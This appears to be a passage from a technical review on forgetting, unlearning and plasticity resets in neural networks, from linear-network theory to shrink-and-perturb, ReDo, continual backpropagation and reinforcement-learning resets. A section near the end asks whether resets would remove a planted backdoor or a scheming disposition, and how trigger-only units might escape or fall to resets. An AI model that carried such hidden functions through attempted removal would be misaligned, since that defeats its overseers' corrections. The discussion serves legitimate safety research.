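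In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) reached the opposite result by replacing the random noise with decay, which multiplies every weight by the same factor r, so that the damaged weights are rw0. They proved that relearning A2 after decay makes performance on A1 worse on average. In simulations with 100 weights and 50 associations in each set, relearning A2 raised the error on A1 by about (1 − r)² per association, roughly doubling the average error of (1 − r)² that decay alone causes.

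To find the reason, split the original weights in the same way as the noise:

w0 = u + c

The part u lies within the span of A2's inputs, and c is perpendicular to them. By itself, u produces all the correct answers for A2. It also adds an arbitrary amount to each output for A1, which c corrects. Decay multiplies both u and c by r, so the correction stays in proportion and every output for A1 is r times its target. Relearning A2 restores u to full strength but leaves the perpendicular part at rc, which is too small to correct for u's effect on A1.

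For an A1 input x with target d, the output after relearning is

rd + (1 − r) x·u

The extra term (1 − r) x·u is unrelated to the target. Its average square is (1 − r)²‖u‖². If the inputs and targets are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the average of ‖u‖² is n2/(n − n2 − 1). In Stone and Jupp's simulation this is 50/49, which explains why the damage came so close to (1 − r)². In the network with 1,000 weights and 90 relearned associations, it would be 90/909, or about a tenth as much. Spare weights therefore reduce the harm from relearning after decay, just as they reduce the benefit after noise.

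### The geometry with two weights

Both results can be drawn in the plane for a network with two weights, a and b. The solutions for each association form a straight line. The lines for A1 and A2 cross at w0, the only point that solves both. If the inputs have length 1, the squared error on an association is the squared distance from its line. Random noise of a fixed size moves the weights to some point on a circle around w0, and relearning A2 then moves them to the nearest point on A2's line.

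Averaged over the whole circle, relearning A2 removes a fraction cos²φ of the error on A1, where φ is the angle between the lines. This is almost all of the error when the lines nearly coincide and none when they are perpendicular. Averaged over all angles, the fraction is one half, which agrees with n2/n for one relearned association and two weights. A single relearning can still increase the error on A1, and Stone and Jupp put the probability that it helps at 0.68 in this smallest network.

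In a numerical example, A2 has input (1, 0) and target 1, so its line is a = 1. A1 has input (0.6, 0.8) and the same target. The lines cross at (1, 0.5), and relearning A2 sets a back to 1 without changing b. The first two rows of the table show two equally likely noise vectors that are mirror images across A2's line. The last two rows show decay with r = 0.5, one with an A1 target of 1 and the other with a target of −1, which puts w0 at (1, −2).

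| Damage | Weights after damage | Error on A1 | Weights after relearning A2 | Error on A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (+0.5, +0.25) | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.25 | (1, 0.75) | 0.04 |
| Noise (−0.5, +0.25) | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.01 | (1, 0.75) | 0.04 |
| Decay, A1 target 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 | (1, 0.25) | 0.04 |
| Decay, A1 target −1 | (0.5, −1) | 0.25 | (1, −1) | 0.64 |

Relearning lowers the average error after noise from 0.13 to 0.04. The two noise vectors are mirror images that lead to the same final point, and the gain from one outweighs the loss from the other. Stone and Jupp prove that this holds for every such pair and use it to show that recovery is more likely than not.

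After decay, relearning raises the average error from 0.25 to 0.34. Restoring a from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.3 to the output for A1 whether the target is 1 or −1, which moves the output closer to the first target and further from the second. Because the output started equally far from the target in both cases, the error rises more in the second case than it falls in the first.

### Shrinking and noise together

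Shrink-and-perturb, which multiplies the weights by λ and adds noise p, causes both kinds of damage at once. Stone and Jupp did not analyze the combination, so the following calculation extends their results and is not in either paper. It assumes that p is isotropic and independent of what the network has learned.

The damaged weights are w1 = λw0 + p. For an A1 input x with target d, the output is

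- λd + x·p before relearning A2
- λd + (1 − λ) x·u + x·p⊥ after relearning A2

where p⊥ is the part of the noise perpendicular to A2's inputs. Relearning removes the rest of the noise but adds the uncorrected effect of u. With unit-variance Gaussian inputs and targets, the expected recovery per association is

(n2/n) · E‖p‖² − (1 − λ)² · n2/(n − n2 − 1)

where E‖p‖² is the average squared length of the noise. For n = 100, n2 = 50, λ = 0.6 and E‖p‖² = 0.1, the noise term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the shrinking term is 0.16 × 50/49 = 0.163. The result is about −0.11, so relearning A2 makes the network worse at A1. The noise would need a squared length of about 0.33 for the two terms to cancel.

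The next table gives the average squared error per A1 association for several combinations, all with n = 100 and n2 = 50. A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

| λ | E‖p‖² | Error before relearning A2 | Error after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | +0.09 |
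| 0 | 4 | 5.00 | 4.02 | +0.98 |

The term λd, the network's remaining memory of A1, is the same in the output formulas before and after relearning. After pure noise, λ is 1, so the memory is still at full strength and relearning only removes some of the noise that obscured it. After shrinking, the memory stays at a fraction λ of its old strength however long the network trains on A2, and only training on A1 can rebuild it.

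In the last row of the table, λ is 0 and nothing of A1 is left, yet the error still falls by 0.98. This happens because the large random weights had produced extreme outputs, and training on A2 made them somewhat less extreme. Someone looking only at the error could mistake the fall for recovered memory of A1. A from-scratch control would show the same fall, since the damaged network is also random at λ = 0.

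Deleting connections at random, as Plaut did, also combines decay with noise. If each weight has a probability f of being set to zero, its average value shrinks to 1 − f times the original, and the variation around that average acts much like noise. Larger original weights produce more noise. So the negative result for decay does not necessarily hold for deletion, even though the deleted weights go to zero.

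A similar calculation helps explain Harvey and Stone's finding. When a linear network starts to learn new associations with random inputs and targets, the effects of the targets cancel out on average, and the first training step slightly shrinks all the weights. Noise usually makes the weights larger than they were, so this shrinkage brings them closer to the old solution. Hinton suggested this explanation to Harvey and Stone. Further training then fits the new targets and disturbs the old associations. Stone and Jupp proved that fully learning a new set in place of A2 gives no more expected recovery than relearning A2, and usually less.

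### From linear networks to deep ones

These results are exact only for a linear network with squared error, independent associations and enough weights to fit them all. Deep networks don't meet most of these conditions. Training them changes several layers at once, so the effect of one weight depends on the others, and related facts share features. Squared error can also mislead about a classifier's performance. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier raises its squared error but doesn't change which answer scores highest. Stone and Jupp acknowledge that their results may have limited application to some nonlinear networks.

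The same experimental design works in large language models, however. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used several unlearning methods to make Llama 3 8B forget sets of facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the forgotten facts (corresponding to A2) and tested it on the remaining fifth (corresponding to A1). They chose facts that give little information about one another, so that the retraining could not teach the model the test answers.

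For test facts from the model's original training, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of its original level after every unlearning method, provided the unlearning had done little harm to other abilities. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

The retraining set had only 628 questions. If unlearning had spread noise evenly over 8 billion weights, the linear formula would predict almost no recovery from so few examples, even though one question can constrain many weights. Unlearning probably changed the model in a few directions that affected all the facts together, so correcting it on some facts also corrected it on the others. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) supports this explanation with work on small networks. It reports that even unrelated training after a concept is erased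 moves the weights along the direction of the erasure more than random drift would.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed recovery without retraining on the old material and traced its cause. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. The answers for one group of people, A, came from one half of the possible answers, and the answers for another group, B, came from the other half. They then trained the network only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Its recall of facts about A collapsed, partly returned as it learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

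To explain this, they built a small model with two layers of weights. Each fact has an input vector

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is the same for all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the inputs have in common. Because all the new answers lie in the same half, the first training steps push every internal representation in the same direction, including those of the old facts. The speed of this shift is proportional to α. The network now favors answers from B's half for every question, so it gets the facts about A wrong, but the differences between those facts are still largely intact.

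A normalization step then reverses the shift. It rescales each internal representation to a fixed length, so a large shared component leaves less room for the part specific to each fact. Early on, this doesn't harm the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, its correct answers depend on those specific parts, so training reduces the shared shift for new and old facts alike. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization, the network never recovered the facts about A. A purely linear network therefore cannot show this kind of recovery.

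In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. The old facts were still stored but masked by a disturbance, as in the linear calculation after noise. In the transformer, however, the disturbance was a single shift common to all the old facts, and training on new facts was enough to undo it.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its recall of known facts fell and then recovered when they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Recall did not recover when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, probably because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. Removing the largest single direction from the change in each weight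 matrix restored most of the old facts in this case too, while removing a random direction had no effect. The researchers caution that they tested only one pretrained model and that the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

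## Shrink-and-perturb and the resetting of idle units

In the linear calculations, shrinking the weights and adding noise only damaged the network. Ash and Adams introduced this procedure, called shrink-and-perturb, to make a trained network learn better from new data while keeping what it already knows. For the same purpose, other researchers reset only the units that contribute little to the output. Both kinds of reset treat plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn. Their inventors want them to remove as little as possible, so these methods show how much of a network can change while its functions survive.

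### The warm-start problem

When new data arrive every day, a warm start continues training from yesterday's weights, which seems less wasteful than training a new network from random weights each time. Ash and Adams tested warm starts by training image classifiers on half of a dataset until they converged, then on all of it. For comparison, they trained freshly initialized networks on all the data from the beginning. Both groups fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks were usually less accurate on new images.

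| Data | Model | Training algorithm | Accuracy from scratch (%) | Accuracy after warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | SGD | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |

SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The accuracies are low partly because Ash and Adams used a small, constant learning rate and did not vary the training images. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost very little accuracy from a warm start.

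Training a ResNet for a few epochs on the first half of the data was enough to lower its final accuracy. Ash and Adams then searched for combinations of learning rate and batch size at which a warm start did not lower accuracy. They found some, but those networks took about as long to train as freshly initialized ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Ash and Adams infer that these networks had forgotten the first round of training. The training times are better evidence for this than the weights, because two networks can compute similar functions with very different weights.

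In one set of runs, warm-started networks finished training in 13.6 minutes on average and fresh ones in 34.0 minutes. If the target is to finish training, the savings are 1 − 13.6/34.0 = 0.6. But the warm-started networks ended at 50.8% accuracy and the fresh ones at 55.2%, so there were no savings for a target of 55%.

### Why shrinking preserves the answer

Ash and Adams apply the shrink-and-perturb rule, θ ← λθ + p, before each new round of training. In practice, they take the noise p from a freshly initialized network and multiply it by a small factor, so each layer's noise is proportional to the usual size of its starting weights.

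Shrinking alone does not change a classifier's answers in a common type of network, one with ReLU units and no biases (constants that units add to their weighted sums). A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number λ also multiplies its output by λ. If every weight is multiplied by λ, the first layer's outputs are too. The second layer has both smaller inputs and smaller weights, so its outputs are multiplied by λ². After L layers, every output has been multiplied by λ^L. The highest output is therefore still the highest, and the network gives the same answer.

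Its confidence does fall. A classifier usually converts its outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between outputs. Consider a three-layer network that chooses between two classes and gives 95% probability to the first:

- The two outputs differ by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
- Shrinking with λ = 0.4 multiplies both outputs by 0.4³ = 0.064, so they now differ by 0.188.
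- The probability of the first class becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.188)), or about 55%.

With ten classes, the fall is larger. If the network gives the other nine classes equal probabilities, the same shrinking lowers the first class from 95% to about 13% and raises each of the others to about 10%, so the first class is still the network's answer. Multiplying each layer's weights by 1/0.4 = 2.5 would restore the network exactly, though someone who looked only at the probabilities might think it had lost nearly everything it had learned.

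### Balancing the gradients

Ash and Adams attribute the benefit of shrinking to its effect on gradients. After a warm start, the network already fits the old examples, so they produce small gradients, while new examples produce much larger ones. Ash and Adams measured both during the second round of training and found a wide gap in warm-started networks, which shrink-and-perturb made much smaller.

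In the two-class example, with softmax and cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the probability of the correct class and 1. An old example that the network gets right with 95% confidence has a gap of 0.05, while a new one that it gets wrong with the same confidence has a gap of 0.95, which is 19 times as large. After shrinking with λ = 0.4, the gaps are 0.45 and 0.55, so the new example's gradient is only about 1.2 times as large as the old one's. The smaller weights also scale down both gradients, but by the same factor, so they don't change this ratio.

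This can't be the whole explanation. Ash and Adams tried shrinking and perturbing only the last layer, which also lowers the network's confidence, but the resulting networks did no better than after an ordinary warm start. Penalizing overconfident answers during training did not close the gap either. They conclude that all the weights need to change, at least in complex networks, but they do not show why.

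### Networks with biases

Most real networks have biases, and shrinking these by the same factor as the weights distorts what the network computes. In the three-layer example, the third layer's weighted signals shrink by 0.4³ = 0.064, but its biases shrink only by 0.4, so the biases become 6.25 times as strong relative to the signals. Ash and Adams found that the accuracy of such a network on CIFAR-10 fell only when λ was below about 0.6. A ResNet lost accuracy only under extreme shrinking, because batch normalization compensated for the smaller signals.

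The distortion is avoidable. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that a ReLU network with biases keeps all its predictions when its weights shrink, provided each layer's biases are multiplied by the product of the shrink factors for that layer and all earlier ones. With λ = 0.4 in every layer, the biases are multiplied by 0.4 in the first layer, 0.16 in the second and 0.064 in the third. A network trained on CIFAR-10 and scaled this way kept the same test accuracy at every factor tested, whereas ordinary scaling lowered accuracy more as the factor became more extreme.

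After up to 50 more epochs of training, both kinds of scaled network exceeded the original network's best accuracy. The full method, Soft Weight Rescaling, moves the size of each layer's weights slightly back toward its initial value after every training step. A network can therefore become easier to improve without losing any of its answers, so better learning after a reset is not evidence that the reset removed anything.

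### Trading accuracy for training time

To compare values of λ, Ash and Adams gave a ResNet 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images at a time and trained it to convergence after each addition. With a noise scale of 0.01 and λ = 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch after each addition and trained much faster. Smaller values of λ sometimes gave better accuracy than retraining from scratch and were still faster, although training time rose as λ fell.

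The treated network reached the same performance as the from-scratch control with less training (positive savings), so the old weights helped. Most of their contribution probably survived the reset and didn't have to be relearned, because shrinking at λ = 0.6 does almost no harm to the answers of either type of network that Ash and Adams tested, and the noise was small.

Adding noise without shrinking the weights gave a much worse trade-off. The next table shows results for warm starts on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise.

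| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.0001 | 52.9 | 16.5 |
| 0.001 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 165.3 |
| Fresh network | 55.2 | 34.0 |

With the most noise, training took almost five times as long as training from scratch and still ended with slightly lower accuracy. Noise damages the learned function, as it did in the linear network, whereas shrinking mostly reduces confidence. But adding a little noise after shrinking improved both accuracy and training speed.

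Ash and Adams also tested networks that had first learned a different dataset. The old weights usually helped when only a few examples of the new task were available, but a fresh network was often better with more data. Shrink-and-perturb with λ = 0.3 did at least as well as the better of the two in both cases, so the user does not have to guess how much data makes a fresh network the better choice.

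### Plasticity loss over thousands of tasks

A warm start involves only one or a few changes in the data. To find out what happens after thousands of changes, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, built a test called Continual ImageNet. In each task, a convolutional network learns to distinguish two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It makes 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classifies 200 new ones. The researchers then reset the output layer's weights to zero and move on to another pair of classes. On average the tasks are equally hard, so falling accuracy means the network is getting worse at learning.

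Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The researchers tried many learning rates and network designs and found a severe decline in most of them. Well-tuned networks typically improved over the first few tasks before declining.

The same group's *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports further tests. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on five classes of CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. At every stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes, which is the control a regrowth experiment needs. At first the older network was more accurate, so its earlier training helped. It began to fall behind after about 40 classes, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the control's.

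Three changes accompanied the decline. The weights grew, which tends to slow learning. The outputs of different units became more redundant. Many units also died, meaning they output zero for every example. In a network that learned 800 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels in a different order, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end. A dead ReLU unit receives no gradient, so training can't revive it unless its inputs change.

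Methods that kept the weights small reduced plasticity loss. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet. A version of shrink-and-perturb that shrinks the weights slightly and adds noise at every training step also worked well there. Ash and Adams's version does this only once per round of data. Too much noise made plasticity loss much worse, and too little had no effect.

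### Continual backpropagation

The method that worked best in these image tests was continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed to reset a few of the least useful units throughout training. To rank the units, it keeps a running utility score for each one:

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, the sum runs over its outgoing weights w, and η is 0.99. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 has a current contribution of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A unit's score is low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small in magnitude.

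The replacement rate sets how many units the algorithm resets. In the CIFAR-100 test it was 10⁻⁵ per step, or about one unit every 200 steps in the last layer of 512 units. The algorithm draws new incoming weights from the initial distribution and sets the outgoing weights to zero. This gives the new unit a utility of zero, so the algorithm would pick it again at once. To prevent that, the algorithm does not reset new units until they reach a minimum age, which was 1,000 steps in this test.

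Zeroing the outgoing weights keeps the reset from disturbing the network. The next layer receives the unit's output multiplied by those weights, so the new unit initially contributes nothing. The network loses only the old unit's contribution, which was small because the unit had low utility. If the old unit was dead, the network's outputs do not change.

The new unit starts with no influence but can still learn. The gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output, which is no longer always zero. Training therefore changes the outgoing weights first, and once these differ from zero, gradients also reach the incoming weights.

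Continual backpropagation eliminated plasticity loss on CIFAR-100 and reached a final accuracy of 76.13% on all 100 classes. It also helped a simulated ant-like robot learn to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On a floor with constant friction, ordinary PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. With continual backpropagation and a little L2 regularization, PPO kept improving through all 50 million steps.

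The CIFAR-100 experiment ran for about a million steps, so at the stated rate the algorithm made more than 5,000 replacements in a layer of 512 units. It may have replaced the same unsuccessful units many times and kept the useful ones. So the number of units an algorithm resets is a poor measure of how much knowledge it removes.

Dohare and colleagues did not test whether old knowledge survived without further training on it. Continual ImageNet never returns to an earlier pair of classes. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network kept training on all the old classes, so its accuracy on them could come from surviving weights or from relearning.

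### Recycling dormant neurons

Reinforcement learning is especially hard on plasticity because the targets keep changing as the agent improves. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action, and introduced a method called ReDo (Recycling Dormant neurons). They measure how idle a neuron is by a simpler score than Dohare and colleagues':

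s = average |activation| of the neuron / average |activation| in its layer

A neuron's score is its average absolute activation over a batch of inputs, divided by the average for its layer. The neuron counts as dormant if its score is at most a threshold τ. If the layer average is 2 and a neuron averages 0.1, its score is 0.05, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025.

As DQN agents learned to play Atari games, more and more of their neurons became dormant. To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed the same and rose when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs. It also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, so that their inputs did not change. Changing targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing inputs.

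Neurons that became dormant usually stayed dormant. When Sokar and colleagues permanently removed them during training, the agents performed as well as before, so they evidently didn't need those neurons for the games they were playing.

Another experiment showed that the old weights could slow learning. The researchers took an agent whose network had many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialized network improved steadily under the same training. The old weights therefore produced negative savings, although the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the dormant neurons.

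ReDo checks for dormant neurons every 1,000 steps in most of the DQN experiments. Like continual backpropagation, it gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. At τ = 0, the reset leaves the network's outputs unchanged on the inputs used for the check. Sokar and colleagues found that τ = 0.1 worked better, even though resets at that threshold slightly change the outputs. Random outgoing weights gave worse results than zeros because they disturbed what the network computed.

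Across 17 Atari games, ReDo beat both weight decay and periodic resets of a late layer when agents did four times the usual amount of training per unit of experience. Agents without ReDo performed much worse at this training rate. Agents with ReDo did almost as well as ordinary agents that took the same number of training steps but had four times as much experience of the games.

ReDo made less difference on simulated robot tasks. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the standard networks were already larger than those tasks required. When they halved the width of the networks controlling a simulated ant, ReDo raised the average score from 3,964 to 4,472, but the results varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence.

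The choice of neurons was essential. When the researchers recycled the same number of neurons at random, or the most active ones, performance collapsed. The active neurons clearly held skills that the agents needed. But the researchers repeated these resets every 1,000 steps, which gave the agents little time to recover, so we can't tell from the collapse how quickly the skills would have returned after a single reset.

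### Resets of single weights and other refinements

In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues proposed resetting individual weights instead of whole units. As *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes it, their method ranks weights either by size, |w|, or by |w · g|, where g is the gradient for that weight. The second measure estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The method then resets the lowest-ranked weights to new random values or to the mean of the initial distribution.

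In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested many remedies for plasticity loss on agents that learn only from their current behavior, such as those trained with PPO. Several methods that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no treatment. The methods they call regenerative helped consistently.

Plasticity loss may also be a smaller problem for language models during short sequences of fine-tuning. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned math problems in Chinese, programming in English and question answering in French, one after another. The later tasks became only slightly harder to fit. The experiment had only three tasks, compared with thousands in Continual ImageNet, so it does not rule out a larger loss after more tasks. The paper measures the benefit of a reset by the relative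 reduction in the area under the loss curve. This measure covers the whole course of learning, so unlike the savings formula, it does not require choosing a single performance target.

### How much knowledge the resets destroy

Recent comparisons have begun to examine the drawbacks of resets as well as what they restore. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared shrink-and-perturb, continual backpropagation, ReDo, full resets and several other methods on image classification. In one test, the networks started with 10% of the data and received another 10% at each of ten stages, with a reset between stages.

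Accuracy fell sharply right after each full reset and after DASH, a method that uses the training data to decide how much to shrink different weights. Shrink-and-perturb avoided these drops but ended with lower accuracy than Han and colleagues' own method, FIRE, in most tests. FIRE caused little or no drop. Continual backpropagation and ReDo did poorly overall, unlike in their inventors' own tests. Han and colleagues cite earlier work which found that preserving a network's ability to fit its training data does little to improve its accuracy on new data.

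FIRE replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This is the closest matrix to W that stretches every input direction equally (for a matrix with at least as many rows as columns). Training tends to make a layer amplify some directions and nearly suppress others. FIRE keeps the directions but evens out the amplification, which strengthens weak directions relative to strong ones. If an unwanted function depended on a weak direction, FIRE might make it more prominent, although Han and colleagues did not test this.

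They measure the loss of old knowledge by the squared distance between the weights before and after the reset. They prove that a small distance limits how much the network's internal representations can change. However, the weights can move far without the network losing anything. For example, multiplying the weights of a ReLU network without biases by λ = 0.4 moves them by a squared distance of 0.36‖W‖² but changes none of the network's answers.

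The drop in accuracy right after a reset is more informative, but it can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the reset has only hidden. Palit and colleagues make the same objection to any accuracy measured at a single point in training. Accuracy later recovered in Han and colleagues' tests, but the networks retrained on all the old data, so the recovery doesn't show whether the knowledge had been lost or hidden. Han and colleagues name this access to past data as the main limitation of their work.

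Their language-model test gives a better idea of how useful the old weights were. They trained a GPT model with 0.1 billion weights on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then on a mixture of those articles and other web text. Fully resetting the model before the second phase gave worse results than not resetting it, even though the model had already lost some plasticity. FIRE and shrink-and-perturb both did better than no reset. The old weights evidently held something that the second phase of training did not replace, though the experiment does not show whether it was specific knowledge or a general ability to process text.

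*Forget Forgetting* (2025), which studies networks that can store most or all of their past examples, shows the importance of old data even more clearly. It argues that if a network has access to all its past examples, re-initializing its weights before each task restores plasticity and also prevents forgetting. The network can relearn its old skills from the stored data, so the weights don't need to retain anything.

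*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures lost knowledge more directly, by scoring how much a network retains about earlier kinds of images when they recur. In test-time adaptation, a network keeps adjusting its weights to the unlabelled images it encounters in use, and resets prevent errors from building up. Negative scores indicate forgetting. With resets alone, the scores on four recurrences ranged from −1.94 to −0.56 in one comparison and from −0.52 to −0.10 in another.

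The scores became positive when the researchers added a penalty that kept important weights close to their pre-reset values. This regrowth is deliberate, since the penalty uses a record of the old weights to guide training back to them. The result also shows that a reset can destroy knowledge that ordinary adaptation doesn't restore. However, the losses were small, and the paper's measure covers familiar types of images that the network is shown again, rather than a function that is never used again.

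### What happens to an unwanted function

A successful plasticity reset helps the network learn new tasks better, but it may not remove an unwanted function. For shrinking alone, the proof for ReLU networks without biases holds for every input, including one that contains a backdoor's trigger. At any positive λ, the network would give the same answer to the trigger, only with less confidence. In the linear analysis, a shrunken memory stays weak if retraining does not reinforce it, but even a weak output can decide a classifier's answer if it is still the highest.

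A language model that samples words according to their probabilities would be affected more. Lower confidence would make it produce everything it had learned less often, including the unwanted behavior. Retraining on ordinary text would have to raise the model's confidence again, and because the same weights process all inputs, this could also make the unwanted behavior more likely. Removal would have to come from the noise or the retraining, which is why researchers on unlearning use nearly the same formula with much heavier noise, as a later section describes. Stronger noise also damages useful functions.

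Resets of idle units could have the opposite result for some rare functions. Both rules score a unit on the inputs in current use. If a unit is active only when a trigger is present, it looks dormant on ordinary data, and ReDo would reset it. Continual backpropagation would too, since with η = 0.99 a unit that stops responding loses more than 99% of its utility within 500 steps. The network's accuracy on ordinary data would not change, so nobody would notice the loss.

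This would work only if the function had its own units. A function that shared units with everyday skills would survive, because those units would keep high scores. A scheming disposition might well share most of its units with planning and language, which the model uses all the time. Neither Dohare and colleagues nor Sokar and colleagues planted such a function and tested their resets on it.

Plasticity may also affect removal indirectly, because unlearning is itself a form of learning. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods on successive requests to forget different data. The networks became harder to change as the requests accumulated. On the last request, their accuracy on the data they were supposed to forget was on average about 33% higher than when they had received only that request. In some cases, forgotten data also came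 back during later requests. A reset that restores plasticity might make later requests easier, even if the reset itself removes nothing. But it could also help the network relearn what it had forgotten more quickly, so an experiment would have to measure both effects.

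## Resetting the last layers of reinforcement-learning agents

When Sokar and colleagues repeatedly recycled the most active neurons of their agents, performance collapsed. Other researchers have reset the final layers of reinforcement-learning agents, or their whole networks, and the agents recovered quickly and often surpassed their old scores. They could recover because much of the data they had learned from was stored outside their weights.

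A replay buffer stores the agent's past experience. Each entry, or transition, contains a situation, the action the agent took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. The agent trains on batches drawn from the buffer, so it can learn from the same experience many times. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, which is useful when steps are slow or expensive, but it can also hurt performance. In *AltNet* (2025), raising the ratio from 1 to 8 improved a standard algorithm's scores on simulated control tasks, but a ratio of 32 made them much worse.

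### Primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such failures to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to early experience, which damages later learning. The damage can compound because an agent collects its own training data, and one that performs poorly collects less useful data.

The first experiment used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts future reward. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. Another collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then began normal training. This second agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

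Either the second agent's experience was too poor to learn from, or the agent had lost the ability to learn from it. To find out which was more likely, Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the same task with nine updates per step, and it did badly. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialized agent, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent's data were therefore good enough, but its trained weights were a worse starting point than random ones, so S in the savings formula was negative.

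### Reset schedules and scores

Their remedy was to give the last layers fresh random weights at regular intervals, keep the replay buffer, and resume normal training immediately after each reset. They tested this on SAC and on two algorithms that learn from images: SPR, which plays Atari games, and DrQ, which controls simulated robots.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
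|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks, from exact positions and speeds | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs, ranked by score. On Atari, a score of 1 corresponds to a human player, and the maximum on the control tasks is 1,000. Each score comes from the best settings Nikishin and colleagues found for that method. The gains for SPR and DrQ were clear, but the 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlapped (389–609 without resets and 549–753 with them).

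The benefit depended strongly on the replay ratio. These are SAC's scores at three ratios, with its other settings unchanged:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |

At one update per step, resets seem to have lowered the score, although the confidence intervals overlap. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled it. Resets therefore helped mainly by letting agents make many more updates on the same experience.

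### Where the recovered skill comes from

SAC is the clearest case because its resets left no trained layer in place. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, the agent's score dropped after each reset and returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. The agent must therefore have relearned the skill from the replay buffer, with some help from the new experience it gathered after the reset.

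A suitable from-scratch control here is a new network with the same buffer. A reset SAC agent is exactly that, so S is zero by construction. Compared with a new agent that has an empty buffer, the reset agent would show large savings, but all of them would come from the stored data. Recovery also looks fast partly because it is measured in environment steps rather than updates. At 32 updates per step, 3,000 steps include 96,000 updates, so the network had plenty of training to relearn the task.

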